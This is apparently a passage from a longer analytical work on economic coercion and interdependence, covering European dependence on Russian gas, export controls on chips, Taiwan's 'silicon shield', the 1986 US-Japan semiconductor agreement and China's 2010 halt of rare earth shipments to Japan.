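In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the gas the European Union imported and almost 40% of the gas it used, according to *A 10-Point Plan to Reduce the European Union's Reliance*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Germany bought more than half its gas from Russia. Russia needed the trade too. The IEA's *Energy Fact Sheet* puts oil and gas revenue at 45% of Russia's federal budget that year, and the Energy Transitions Commission's *The energy security implications of Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022) puts sales to Europe alone at about a quarter. Most of the gas travelled through pipelines that ended in Europe, so Russia could not easily sell it elsewhere.

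German governments had defended this trade for half a century on political as well as commercial grounds. In 1970 West Germany agreed to supply steel pipes in return for Soviet gas, as part of Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of easing tension with the Eastern bloc. Politicians later called this reasoning *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. They argued that a government in Moscow that depended on European customers would have more to lose from a confrontation, and that regular contact might gradually make it more liberal. The gas kept flowing through the crises of the early 1980s, which seemed to support the first of these claims.

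Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 should have raised doubts. The EU imposed sanctions but exempted gas, and the following year European companies joined the Russian state exporter Gazprom in planning Nord Stream 2, a new pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Construction finished in September 2021. Moscow could reasonably conclude that Europe would keep buying Russian gas no matter what Russia did in Ukraine.

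Gazprom had meanwhile made Europe more vulnerable. The EU's energy regulator, ACER (2026), records that the company stopped its direct spot sales in the summer of 2021 and was slow to refill its large European storage sites before winter. Over the next few months, Western governments threatened severe sanctions if Russia attacked Ukraine, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

### Who lost what, and for how long

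Russia itself made most of the cuts in gas supply that followed. Gazprom stopped deliveries to buyers who refused to pay in roubles, then cut flows through the original Nord Stream pipeline, which explosions wrecked in September 2022. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil that year but did not carry out its strongest economic threat against Russia, a ban on gas. This was partly because its members disagreed about how fast to give up Russian gas, according to OSW's *End of Russian gas imports to the EU* (2026).

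Europe's losses were large and came early. In August 2022 the wholesale price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level in the 2010s. The think tank Bruegel calculated that EU governments set aside over €500 billion to shield households and companies from energy costs. Russia's oil and gas revenue rose that year because prices were so high. Europe had been buying almost half of Russia's crude oil exports, but tankers could carry the oil to India and China instead.

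Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Russia's Global Energy Role* (2024) reports that Russia's pipeline gas exports to Europe fell by 83% between 2021 and 2023, and that Russia lacked the capacity to redirect most of that gas. In 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

Europe replaced the gas faster than almost anyone had expected. Russia had supplied 35–45% of the EU's gas for decades. By September 2023 its pipelines supplied about 8%, and its shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG) another 5–6%, according to ACER. Norway, the United States and Algeria sold Europe more gas, and the European Commission estimates that demand fell 17% between August 2022 and January 2025.

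In the worked example at the start, a penalty that lasted four years was worth only about a third of a permanent one. Russia's power to hurt Europe by withholding gas lasted about two years. Russia went to war, yet its own loss of pipeline sales will probably last much longer, because a new route to China takes years to build and would serve a buyer with other suppliers.

President Putin may have valued control of Ukraine more than any income he could lose. Or he may have expected a quick victory that Europe would accept, as it had largely accepted the annexation of Crimea. If he misjudged the penalty, a more believable threat might have deterred him, and Miller's work on nuclear programmes suggests that a government that makes this mistake may give way once it feels the actual penalty. Russia kept fighting for years after its losses had become clear. That favours the first explanation, though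 ending a failed war is also politically risky, and Moscow could not be sure that withdrawal would end the sanctions.

Giving up the last of the gas has been much harder. The EU adopted a permanent ban only in January 2026, covering LNG under long-term contracts from 1 January 2027 and pipeline gas from autumn 2027. Then the closure of the Strait of Hormuz took most Qatari LNG off the market. *Europe's diversification paradox* (Piria, Szulecki and Lentschig, 2026) found that gas imports from Russia into the European Economic Area, which includes Norway, rose by 14% in the first half of 2026, to 22 billion cubic metres. Some EU members asked to postpone the ban. In December, Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) reported that buyers were still taking large deliveries.

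Europe also became dependent on the United States, which supplied 40% of the area's imported gas in that half-year, twice Russia's share. In April the US ambassador to the EU warned of a "long, cold and costly winter" unless Brussels suspended or weakened its rules on methane emissions. The Commission suspended the penalties in July, and Piria and colleagues note that the ambassador was pressing for further concessions within weeks.

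### What the chip embargo on Russia achieved

The allies acted much faster on chips than on gas. On the day of the invasion, the United States restricted sales to Russia of chips and other electronics with military uses, including many made abroad with American technology. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar rules. Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips, so the embargo was credible and easy to impose because it cost the sellers almost nothing.

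The cutoff of chips to Russia worked best on those made to order. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces most of the world's advanced processors, stopped making the ones that Russian companies had designed for their own computers, and no Russian plant could make them. But missiles and drones mostly contain ordinary chips that distributors sell in bulk, and the manufacturer often does not know who the final customer is.

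These chips reached Russia through other countries. *How Effective is US Strategic Deterrence?* (Lad, Schramm and colleagues) cites reports that up to 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 came from China. Russian customs data for 2022 show that most of the goods arriving this way were made for American and European companies by factories in third countries, not in China. EU trade with several Central Asian countries also jumped after the invasion.

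The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the electronics and other goods on the allies' list of battlefield items were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. But economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. The embargo made the war more expensive for Russia but did not deprive it of the chips it needed. Similarly, CoCom could slow the Soviet Union but could not stop a willing seller from supplying it.

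### Copeland's theory and the oil embargo of 1941

Liberal thinkers have long argued that trade prevents war by making war more expensive. Realists answer that a country dependent on foreigners for vital goods has a reason to seize control of them. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that either view can be right, depending more on what leaders expect to happen to trade than on its current volume.

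A simple version of his reasoning takes a country for which continued trade is worth 20. A cut-off would cost it 20, because its industry has come to rely on foreign supplies. If q is the chance, in its leaders' eyes, that trade will continue, then staying at peace is worth

20q − 20(1 − q)

This comes to 16 when q is 0.9 and to −8 when q is 0.3. If the leaders expect war to leave them 5 worse off, they choose peace in the first case and war in the second, although current trade is the same in both. They choose war whenever q is below 0.375. A country with only 4 at stake would never choose war on these grounds, because even a certain cut-off would do it less harm than fighting. Heavy dependence therefore makes a government less likely to go to war if it expects trade to continue, but more likely to if it expects to be cut off.

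Japan in 1941 is the starkest example. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States while fighting a war of conquest in China. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, Washington froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in. Japan had stored enough oil for two years at most, and less if it fought a major war. It could withdraw from its conquests, as the United States demanded, or seize the Dutch oilfields while it still had fuel for its fleet. It chose to seize the oilfields, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December as it went to war.

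Five days earlier the Japanese envoy Saburo Kurusu had reportedly told American officials that his people thought it "preferable to fight rather than to yield to pressure". Paul Saunders, who quotes him in the discussion by Lad and colleagues, concludes that countries under sanctions often see them as war by other means. The compliance condition offers a narrower explanation, that a threatened loss deters only while the target can still avoid it on terms it can accept. By autumn 1941 Japan was already bearing the loss and could end it only by giving up its gains in China, so the embargo no longer gave it a reason to keep the peace.

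A critic can object that Japan's own aggression led to the embargo. Had Japan left China alone, it could have kept buying American oil, so the pessimism about trade that Copeland uses to explain Japan's policy was partly a result of that policy. He replies, in effect, by pointing to the earlier tariffs and closed imperial markets of the 1930s, which convinced many Japanese leaders that they could not rely on foreign trade. Both accounts have some merit, but neither suggests that Japan wanted only oil.

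Russia fits Copeland's theory less well. In 2021 it had a newly completed pipeline to its best customer and contracts running for years. Europe's climate plans pointed to lower gas sales in the long run, but hardly to a sudden cut-off. The theory would predict restraint from a government with those prospects.

### Taiwan's "silicon shield"

Taiwan's leaders sometimes claim that the world's need for its chips protects the island from a Chinese invasion. They call this the "silicon shield", according to Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). One argument for the claim is that China would ruin itself by attacking, because its electronics industry depends on Taiwanese components. The other is that the United States and its allies would fight to keep China from taking the chip factories. Only the first concerns mutual economic cost, and it could hold even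 if nobody came to Taiwan's defence.

In 2023 RAND, an American research organisation, judged that the highest-end chips were made almost entirely in Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group counted a broader range of chips and found that Taiwan had 69% of the world's 2022 capacity for processors and similar chips below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. Smaller nominal sizes indicate newer manufacturing methods. By late 2025 TSMC alone earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking.

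In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or military action. In early 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a full war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, and would shrink Taiwan's economy by 40% in the first year, China's by 16.7% and America's by 6.7%. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how much trade would stop and how soon companies would find other suppliers, but even a loss several times smaller would be a severe recession for China.

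China might also be tempted to attack because capturing the factories intact could give it control of one of the most important inputs in the world economy. But Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, gives a good reason to doubt that China could use them. TSMC relies on complex inputs from the United States, which would probably stop coming after a conquest. Its plants also need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, so China would more likely end up with idle factories than with a monopoly.

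American export controls are a larger problem for the shield. They already bar China from buying many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so a war would not deprive China of those chips. China still imports huge numbers of less advanced Taiwanese components, so some deterrent remains, but each new restriction weakens it.

New factories abroad could have a similar effect on Taiwan's protectors. The American industry study forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres would fall from 69% to 47% by 2032, while the American share would rise from zero to 28%. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to $250 billion of investment in American chipmaking, backed by another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, suggests that the deal may give more Americans a stake in Taiwan's security. But it may also persuade Beijing that limited pressure, such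 as a blockade presented as a customs inspection, would lead Washington to push Taipei into concessions to calm the markets. The United States will still need Taiwan's factories for years, so for now deterrence probably depends more on American politics than on where the chips are made.

### Christensen's case for the peace of East Asia

The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that transnational production, in which companies make parts of one product in several countries, has helped keep the peace across East Asia. A war would disrupt a country's own factories as well as cut off its foreign customers. The region has rising powers, disputed islands and bitter memories of war, and in 1993 the scholar Aaron Friedberg called it "ripe for rivalry". Yet Christensen points out that no war between states has broken out there since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and no military clash in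 the South China Sea since 1988.

His best evidence is China's restraint in its trade sanctions on Taiwan. Beijing has been deeply unhappy with Taiwan's government since 2016, and the island depends more on the mainland's economy than the reverse. Yet China has aimed its sanctions mainly at goods such as fruit and soft drinks. It has largely spared the electronics and telecommunications products that Chinese manufacturers need, which make up about 70% of Taiwan's exports to the mainland. The example is telling, but it shows restraint in trade policy, where the only stakes are economic. A decision about war would also involve nationalism and the survival of the Communist Party's authority.

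Christensen also cites China's conduct over Ukraine. China had every reason to help Russia, but by 2023 it had not sold large numbers of weapons. He thinks this was almost certainly because the United States had threatened sanctions on whole industries, including ordinary chip plants. In the discussion by Lad and colleagues, Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution concludes the opposite, that Beijing defied the threat by delivering weapons a little at a time. The two accounts differ partly because of timing and partly because of what each counts as a weapon. Chinese companies supplied components and machine tools, many of them for missile production, but China avoided large, open sales of finished arms. The threat seems to have deterred those sales, which would have been the easiest breach to prove.

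The long peace has other possible causes, including American alliances, nuclear weapons and, until fairly recently, the weakness of China's navy. Christensen notes that the Taiwan Strait has seen no serious fighting since 1958, but the two sides barely traded for the first three of those decades. China joined the World Trade Organization, which he treats as a turning point, only in 2001. Trade cannot explain the peace that came before it, though it may have become more important as China's military options improved. Christensen admits that his claim is hard to prove and that transnational production is "hardly a panacea".

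Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe, but this is only indirect evidence that China would attack Taiwan despite the economic losses. Russia sold Europe raw materials. It did not make parts for European factories, and it needed European parts far less than Chinese manufacturers need Taiwanese ones. China would lose inputs, customers and jobs all at once if it attacked Taiwan. Still, the invasion of Ukraine shows that a government can accept very large losses when it wants territory badly enough.

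### Threatening China in advance

Some American analysts want to threaten China with harsher sanctions than Russia faced. Freymann calls this "economic mutually assured destruction" and thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Large economies adapt and reroute goods, and he knows of no great power whose economy collapsed as soon as economic warfare began. He expects China could survive a massive trade disruption for at least several months. A threat to destroy the whole economic relationship over a small provocation is also hard to believe, so Beijing can advance in steps too small to trigger the sanctions.

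Allied governments would hesitate too. In *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined how the United States, Australia, Japan and Britain would respond to strong signs that China would attack or blockade Taiwan within three to six months. They found that the three allies of the United States were highly unlikely to impose sanctions before an attack or blockade without strong American pressure. Japan would worry about retaliation and about its citizens and assets in China. They conclude that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter an attack, but acknowledge that nobody knows how well China has prepared. Chinese jobs still depend heavily on exports.

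Sanctions imposed before an attack would also risk repeating the mistake of 1941, since China would be suffering the penalty while still at peace. Christensen makes this point using the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between coercion, which threatens a penalty the target can avoid by behaving differently, and "brute force", which weakens the target whatever it does. Christensen classes the American controls on advanced chips as brute force. He does not object to the controls themselves, but warns that if such measures spread across the economy, China will expect to lose its trade anyway, which would lower q in Copeland's terms.

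### Entanglement and one-sided dependence

*China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, a RAND paper (Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis, 2025), distinguishes entanglement from "deterrence by dependence". Entanglement is another name for mutual economic cost. Deterrence by dependence relies on other countries needing China more than China needs them, the kind of asymmetry that Hirschman described. The paper finds that China is moving towards the second by strengthening its own critical industries, making foreign buyers depend on its supplies and building a record of retaliating when provoked.

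Any government has an incentive to replace mutual dependence with dependence that restrains only the other side. The United States is also trying to do this by moving chip production home and buying from friendlier countries.

Neither country has reduced its dependence on the other as much as its trade figures suggest. Christensen notes that as American imports from China fell, imports from Vietnam and Mexico rose sharply, but so did Chinese exports to those two countries. Many of the goods Americans now buy from Vietnam and Mexico contain Chinese parts.

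## The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan

The United States and China would each like the other to be the more dependent partner. In the 1980s the United States had that advantage over Japan, an ally that relied on American customers and military protection. The United States used this leverage to obtain an agreement on semiconductors, or chips. Less than eight months after the signing, it imposed tariffs because it judged that Japan was breaking the agreement.

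The dispute was mostly about DRAMs, the memory chips that hold data while a computer is running. One company's DRAMs are almost interchangeable with another's, so companies compete on price. Plants and research are expensive, but each extra chip costs little to make, which tempts companies to cut prices steeply when demand falls. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) reports that American companies' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%.

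In June 1985 the American chip industry's association asked the government to act under Section 301, a law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices, complaining that Japan's market was closed to foreign chips. American companies also accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. Micron, a small producer in Idaho, filed a case on DRAMs, and Intel and two other companies filed one on EPROMs, memory chips that keep data without power. The Commerce Department then opened its own case on newer DRAMs.

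Irwin, who had worked for President Reagan's economic advisers, thinks the evidence was weak. The industry could not identify any Japanese government barrier still in force. The Commerce Department compared prices with its own estimate of costs, which included a profit of at least 8%, so it could find a company guilty of dumping even if the company was not losing money. The one Japanese company that supplied verifiable figures on the older DRAMs had made a profit of more than 8%.

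Japan had good reason to settle anyway. Preliminary dumping duties averaged about 40% on the newer DRAMs and reached 188% on some EPROMs. The final rulings were due at the end of July 1986. In May the House of Representatives had voted 408–5 for retaliation if talks on market access failed. An American negotiator also told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which according to Irwin was apparently a bluff, but a highly credible one. The two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July.

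### What Japan promised

The two governments signed the five-year agreement on 2 September 1986. The United States suspended the dumping cases on EPROMs and newer DRAMs, and Reagan (1986) ordered that the Section 301 case stay suspended only as long as the agreement's commitments were fulfilled. This condition resembled snapback, except that the president had to decide whether to act.

For sales to the United States, the Commerce Department would calculate a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and Japan would prevent exports below it. The American industry wanted the same protection elsewhere. Without it, Japanese companies could have sold their surplus cheaply in Europe and Asia, taking business from American chip makers and giving foreign computer makers a cost advantage. For these third countries, however, Japan agreed in the text only to "monitor, as appropriate" costs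 and export prices to prevent dumping.

The published text on market access was also vague and contained no number, but a confidential side letter included one. In the paragraphs reproduced in The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would grow to "at least slightly above 20 percent" in five years. Japan said that it considered this achievable and would welcome it. It added that the result would depend on competition, on the efforts of foreign sellers and Japanese buyers, and on both governments.

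The United States treated the letter as a commitment, while Japan maintained that it had guaranteed nothing. The wording supports Japan's reading, since a government can hardly guarantee how hard foreign companies will try to sell. But the American trade representative had explicitly asked for 20%, so Japan knew what the United States expected. Keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it also meant that the United States could not publicly show the promise it later accused Japan of breaking.

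### The tariffs of April 1987

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make companies raise prices or buy foreign chips. But it issued export licences under CoCom's rules, and in November 1986 it began examining chip prices when companies applied for one. According to GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report under the world trade rules of the time, some licences took up to three months. In February 1987 MITI also recommended that companies cut output by 10%.

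Many companies evaded this guidance at first, because each gained by selling more while the others held back. Chips became much cheaper in Asia than in the United States, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

At the end of January 1987, the United States gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. The Commerce Department found that in late February Japanese companies were selling DRAMs in third countries at an average of 59.4% of fair value. In March the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. The foreign share of Japan's semiconductor market rose from 8.5% just before the agreement to 8.6% in the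 second half of 1986.

The evidence of cheap sales was strong, although Japan denied dumping and the agreement did not clearly require it to stop such sales. The finding on market access was harder to defend, because the side letter allowed five years and only about six months had passed.

On 17 April Reagan imposed tariffs of 100% on Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, imports worth $300 million a year. Officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping and $165 million to market access. They chose goods made by the main Japanese chip companies, and mostly ones that Americans could easily buy from other suppliers. This kept the cost to the United States low and made the penalty easy to sustain. Kunkel's *Semiconductor agreement* describes these as the first such American sanctions on Japan since the Second World War.

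Irwin writes that Japan was stunned, which suggests it had not fully believed the threat. That month it told Washington it had brought about production cuts and tightened export licensing. MITI's minister met the ten largest chip users in March and May to ask them to buy more foreign chips. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed companies why they should follow the ministry's guidance.

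When Reagan announced the tariffs in *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, he offered to lift them once dumping stopped and access improved. He removed the tariffs imposed over dumping in two steps, on $51 million of goods in June and on the other $84 million in November, when the administration found that Japan was fully complying on dumping in third countries. The tariffs on the remaining $165 million of goods stayed until 1991. These penalties could be eased in proportion to Japan's compliance, whereas the UN sanctions on Iran could only be reimposed all together.

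Japan gave way so quickly on prices partly because compliance was profitable. Lower output raised prices, and market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion on one type of DRAM in 1988. The industry as a whole had little to gain from breaking this part of the agreement. MITI only had to stop individual companies from undercutting the rest, and the tariffs helped it do that.

Market access required the same companies to give up substantial sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan* put expected 1986 chip sales in Japan at $9 billion. A rise in the foreign share from 8.5% to 20% would therefore have moved about $1 billion of sales a year from Japanese to foreign companies, six times the value of the exports still under tariffs. Those tariffs alone could not have made compliance worthwhile, so any pressure had to come mainly from the prospect of further penalties.

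### How the foreign share reached 20 per cent

The figures below use the American count. Those up to 1992 come from Irwin, and the later ones come from Tech Monitor and two Los Angeles Times articles, *Foreign Share of Japanese Semiconductor Market Slips* (1993) and *Foreign Share of Japan Chip Market Sets Record*.

| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| April–June 1986 | 8.5% |
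| January–March 1987 | 9.0% |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6% |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4% |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2% |
| April–June 1993 | 19.2% |
| 1994 | 22.4% |
| 1995 | 25.4% |
| April–June 1996 | 26.4% |

Even this apparently simple measure caused arguments. For the last quarter of 1990, the American count was 13.2% and Japan's was 19%. According to Tech Monitor, Japan included chips that IBM made for its own computers in Japan, while the American figures left them out. By Japan's count, the target was almost met a year early.

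Foreign companies' share of Japan's semiconductor market rose by more than four percentage points in the first two and a half years after the United States imposed the tariffs. It then stalled, even though the tariffs imposed over market access were still in force. Some in the American industry blamed the new trade representative, Carla Hills, who had criticised the 20% figure for foreign market share as "managed trade".

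In June 1991 the two governments signed a new five-year agreement. Japan accepted the 20% figure in the public text, with a deadline at the end of 1992, and the United States dropped the remaining tariffs. The text stated that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The largest increase in the table came after this agreement, when no tariffs were in force. Some threat remained, however. In March 1992 the American industry warned that the agreement was close to failing and called for immediate action.

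One explanation for the jump is that demand for American microprocessors held up while a slump in consumer electronics reduced demand for Japanese chips, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. Irwin accepts that Japan's weak economy helped but finds little evidence in detailed sales data that demand shifted towards American products. He gives more credit to pressure from MITI, which surveyed companies' purchasing plans, and to American companies' greater presence in Japan. *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons, 1999) cites a similar finding by the economist Kenneth Flamm that most of the gain came from foreign companies winning more business, but adds that it is not easy to tell whether government pressure or changing market conditions caused this.

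Japanese officials or executives privately conceded that foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market would not have reached even 13.1% without the agreement, according to Tech Monitor. This account is second-hand, but the admission was awkward for the Japanese side, which was resisting a renewal. The threat of penalties probably produced much of the early rise. It explains less of the rise after 1993, when the boom in personal computers greatly increased demand for chips that American companies made well.

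The agreement expired in July 1996. *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrengement*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, maintained that the agreement had by then achieved its purpose and needed no renewal. The two countries' industry associations replaced it with their own arrangement.

### Why the United States could enforce it

Washington could detect a breach mostly from prices and sales figures, without inspectors in Japanese factories. Japanese companies did have to report their costs, and the CIA helped to prove the sales in Hong Kong. The agreement's vagueness caused more trouble than secrecy did. The Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else* reported that talks between the two industries broke down in 1988 because the Japanese side refused to accept market share as a measure of access. The United States could impose tariffs without settling that argument because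 it alone decided whether Japan had complied.

Japan's electronics companies needed American customers, and the United States could shut out particular products without stopping other trade. Japan also relied on American forces for its defence, which gave its government a reason to avoid a wider quarrel. It is hard to say how much this reliance mattered, since the alliance also restrained the United States. The State Department and the National Security Council were at first reluctant to call an ally an unfair trader.

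It was also much easier for Japan to give way than it was for Park Chung-hee to do so over South Korea's nuclear programme, because the stakes were commercial. A company that lost sales could recover them later or charge higher prices on the rest, and no government had to fear for its survival. If the United States wrongly concluded that Japan had broken the agreement, it could lift the tariffs.

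The United States had lost its advantage by 1991. Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argues that new sanctions could by then have hurt American electronics companies at least as much as Japanese ones. Japan made nearly 90% of the world's DRAMs, so American computer makers could not easily buy them elsewhere.

### Who else paid

Those computer makers had already paid heavily for the agreement. The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a common DRAM had almost doubled. Later minimums were lower, but the price rose again from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, a period in which DRAMs would normally have become much cheaper. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites Flamm's estimate that the increase added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 computer. Irwin attributes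 the increase mainly to booming demand and the Japanese production cuts.

Irwin cites a rough calculation in which American chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign chip makers gained $835 million. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the minimum prices also gave Japanese chip users an advantage over foreign rivals, because they did not apply inside Japan. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised American computer companies against the agreement, and the 1991 version dropped the minimum prices.

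The European Community complained in October 1986 that Japan and the United States were raising chip prices for everyone else. Singapore told the GATT panel that DRAM prices there had risen by 50%. Japan replied that its guidance was not legally binding and that companies had limited exports in their own interest. In 1988 the panel rejected this defence because companies had strong reasons to obey and the system depended on the government. It ruled that Japan's controls on sales to third countries broke the trade rules, but found no evidence that Japan favoured American chips in its own market. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan then began collecting export prices only after the chips had left.

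High prices also attracted new producers. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020) describes how South Korean and Taiwanese companies took advantage of the restrictions on Japan. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai expanded their DRAM businesses, and Micron brought a dumping case against them in 1992. Facing preliminary duties of up to 87%, South Korea offered the United States an agreement like Japan's, including measurable increases in its purchases of American chips. Micron preferred the duties and the US government did not accept the offer, but the final rates were only 0.74–7.19%.

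South Korean companies overtook Japanese companies in DRAMs in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. They might well have done so without the agreement, since they invested heavily for years with their government's encouragement. But Japan's production cuts had raised DRAM prices just as the South Korean companies were entering the market.

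## Supply cut-offs against Japan in 2010 and South Korea in 2019

A country that loses a supply altogether has an even stronger reason to seek or fund new producers than one facing high prices, as buyers of memory chips did in the late 1980s. Rare earth shipments from China to Japan stopped in 2010, and Japan restricted sales of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. Trade figures from the following years give a rough measure of how long a supplier's leverage lasts after it is used.

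### The fishing boat and the missing shipments

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies found that rare earths they had ordered were not leaving Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 25 September without charging him. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, report that Chinese customs offices cleared some shipments a few days later but that delays continued into November. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists 20 November as the end of the stoppage.

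China was then producing 97% of the world's rare earth oxides (Beattie 2015, *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*), and Japan bought between 50% and 60% of China's rare earth exports (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Prices hardly moved at first but rose sharply about three months later, according to *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction*. The price of cerium, which glass makers use for polishing, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to the website HumanProgress. China had also cut its export quota for the whole world by about 40% in 2010, so the dispute with Japan was not the only cause.

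China's government denied that it had stopped shipments, and Premier Wen Jiabao repeated the denial on 8 October. Ifri, a French research institute, pointed out at the time that exporters had nearly used up the year's quota, so a fall in shipments might have had nothing to do with the captain. Johnston argued in 2013 that Japan's import figures did not fit an embargo.

The evidence that China did halt shipments is stronger. Japan's trade ministry surveyed companies that autumn, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Almost half said that Chinese customs had held their goods at the port. Industry observers had expected the quota to last until at least late October, and some Chinese producers with plenty of quota left had been "dissuaded" from exporting. In 2012 an article in the Communist Party's *People's Daily* more or less admitted that China had halted the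 shipments. A short stoppage could easily fail to show up in monthly import totals, because they combine cheap metals with scarce ones and include smuggled goods.

A deliberate stoppage is therefore much more likely than a coincidence, although nobody has published an order from Beijing. Wang and colleagues think officials improvised the stoppage. The two governments had been negotiating over rare earth quotas only weeks earlier, so officials already had rare earth exports in mind.

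Japan released the captain four days after the shipments stopped, but it is hard to say how much the stoppage contributed. Companies were thought to have stocks for several months, so few could have run short by then. China had also detained four Japanese citizens and suspended official visits. China gained nothing on the larger question of who owns the islands. In 2012 Japan's government bought some of them from a private owner, and the Chinese press discussed a second embargo, but none had followed a month into the new crisis. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, suggests this was because another stoppage would have hurt Japan much less than the first. The first had also hurt manufacturers in China that needed Japanese parts containing rare earths.

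### Japan's search for other suppliers

On 1 October 2010, while shipments were still disrupted, Japan's trade ministry invited companies to propose ways of using less Chinese metal. It offered about $513 million in subsidies, and 160 projects qualified. Of these, 65 aimed to use less metal or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven were for new sources of supply.

The best-known new source was Lynas, an Australian company with a mine in Western Australia and a processing plant in Malaysia. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz provided it with $250 million in return for long-term supplies. Vekasi adds that the bank Mitsubishi UFJ bought almost 10% of Lynas's shares.

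Seaman calculates from Japanese customs data that China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 82% in 2010 to 49% in early 2012. Total imports fell too, from 28,500 tonnes in 2010 to 6,100 tonnes in the first half of 2012. A weak economy and the 2011 earthquake explain much of that drop, but magnet makers had also learned to recover up to 30% of their raw material from factory waste, and some glass makers had replaced cerium with zirconium.

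The 49% figure understates China's share, however. Nearly 13% of Japan's imports now came from Vietnam, which was not yet mining much, and almost 2% from Laos, which had no working rare earth mine. Trading companies were sending Chinese metal through third countries. If all the imports from Vietnam and Laos were Chinese, China's true share was about 64%. This rerouting gave Japan some protection because it made shipments bound for Japan harder to single out.

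China's quotas and rising prices might have driven Japan to other suppliers without any dispute over a fishing boat. Vekasi tested this with monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014, using a version of Hirschman's index of concentration:

diversification = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one country's share of imports. Buying 90% from one country and 10% from another gives 0.18, while shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.56. Japan's score rose from about 0.2 before the stoppage to about 0.6. The stoppage had a clear effect on Japan's score even after Vekasi allowed for quotas and prices, which had no significant effect of their own. American buyers faced the same quotas but no embargo, and the stoppage had no measurable effect on their score.

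The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. Vekasi's main variable covers the whole period from September 2010 onward, so it also captures the effects of the 2011 earthquake, which disrupted Japanese industry but not American industry. A second version, based on the frequency of Google searches for rare earths, gives the same result.

Japan, the United States and the European Union also took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. The case concerned China's general export limits, and the WTO never ruled on the undeclared stoppage of 2010. In 2014 it rejected China's argument that the limits protected the environment, and China then dropped its quotas. Beattie gives the market at least as much credit as the ruling, because high prices had already encouraged new supply and Chinese companies had been evading the quotas.

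Low prices then undid part of the progress. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths by weight in early 2018, according to Vekasi, so the share was no lower than six years earlier.

### The new curbs of 2026

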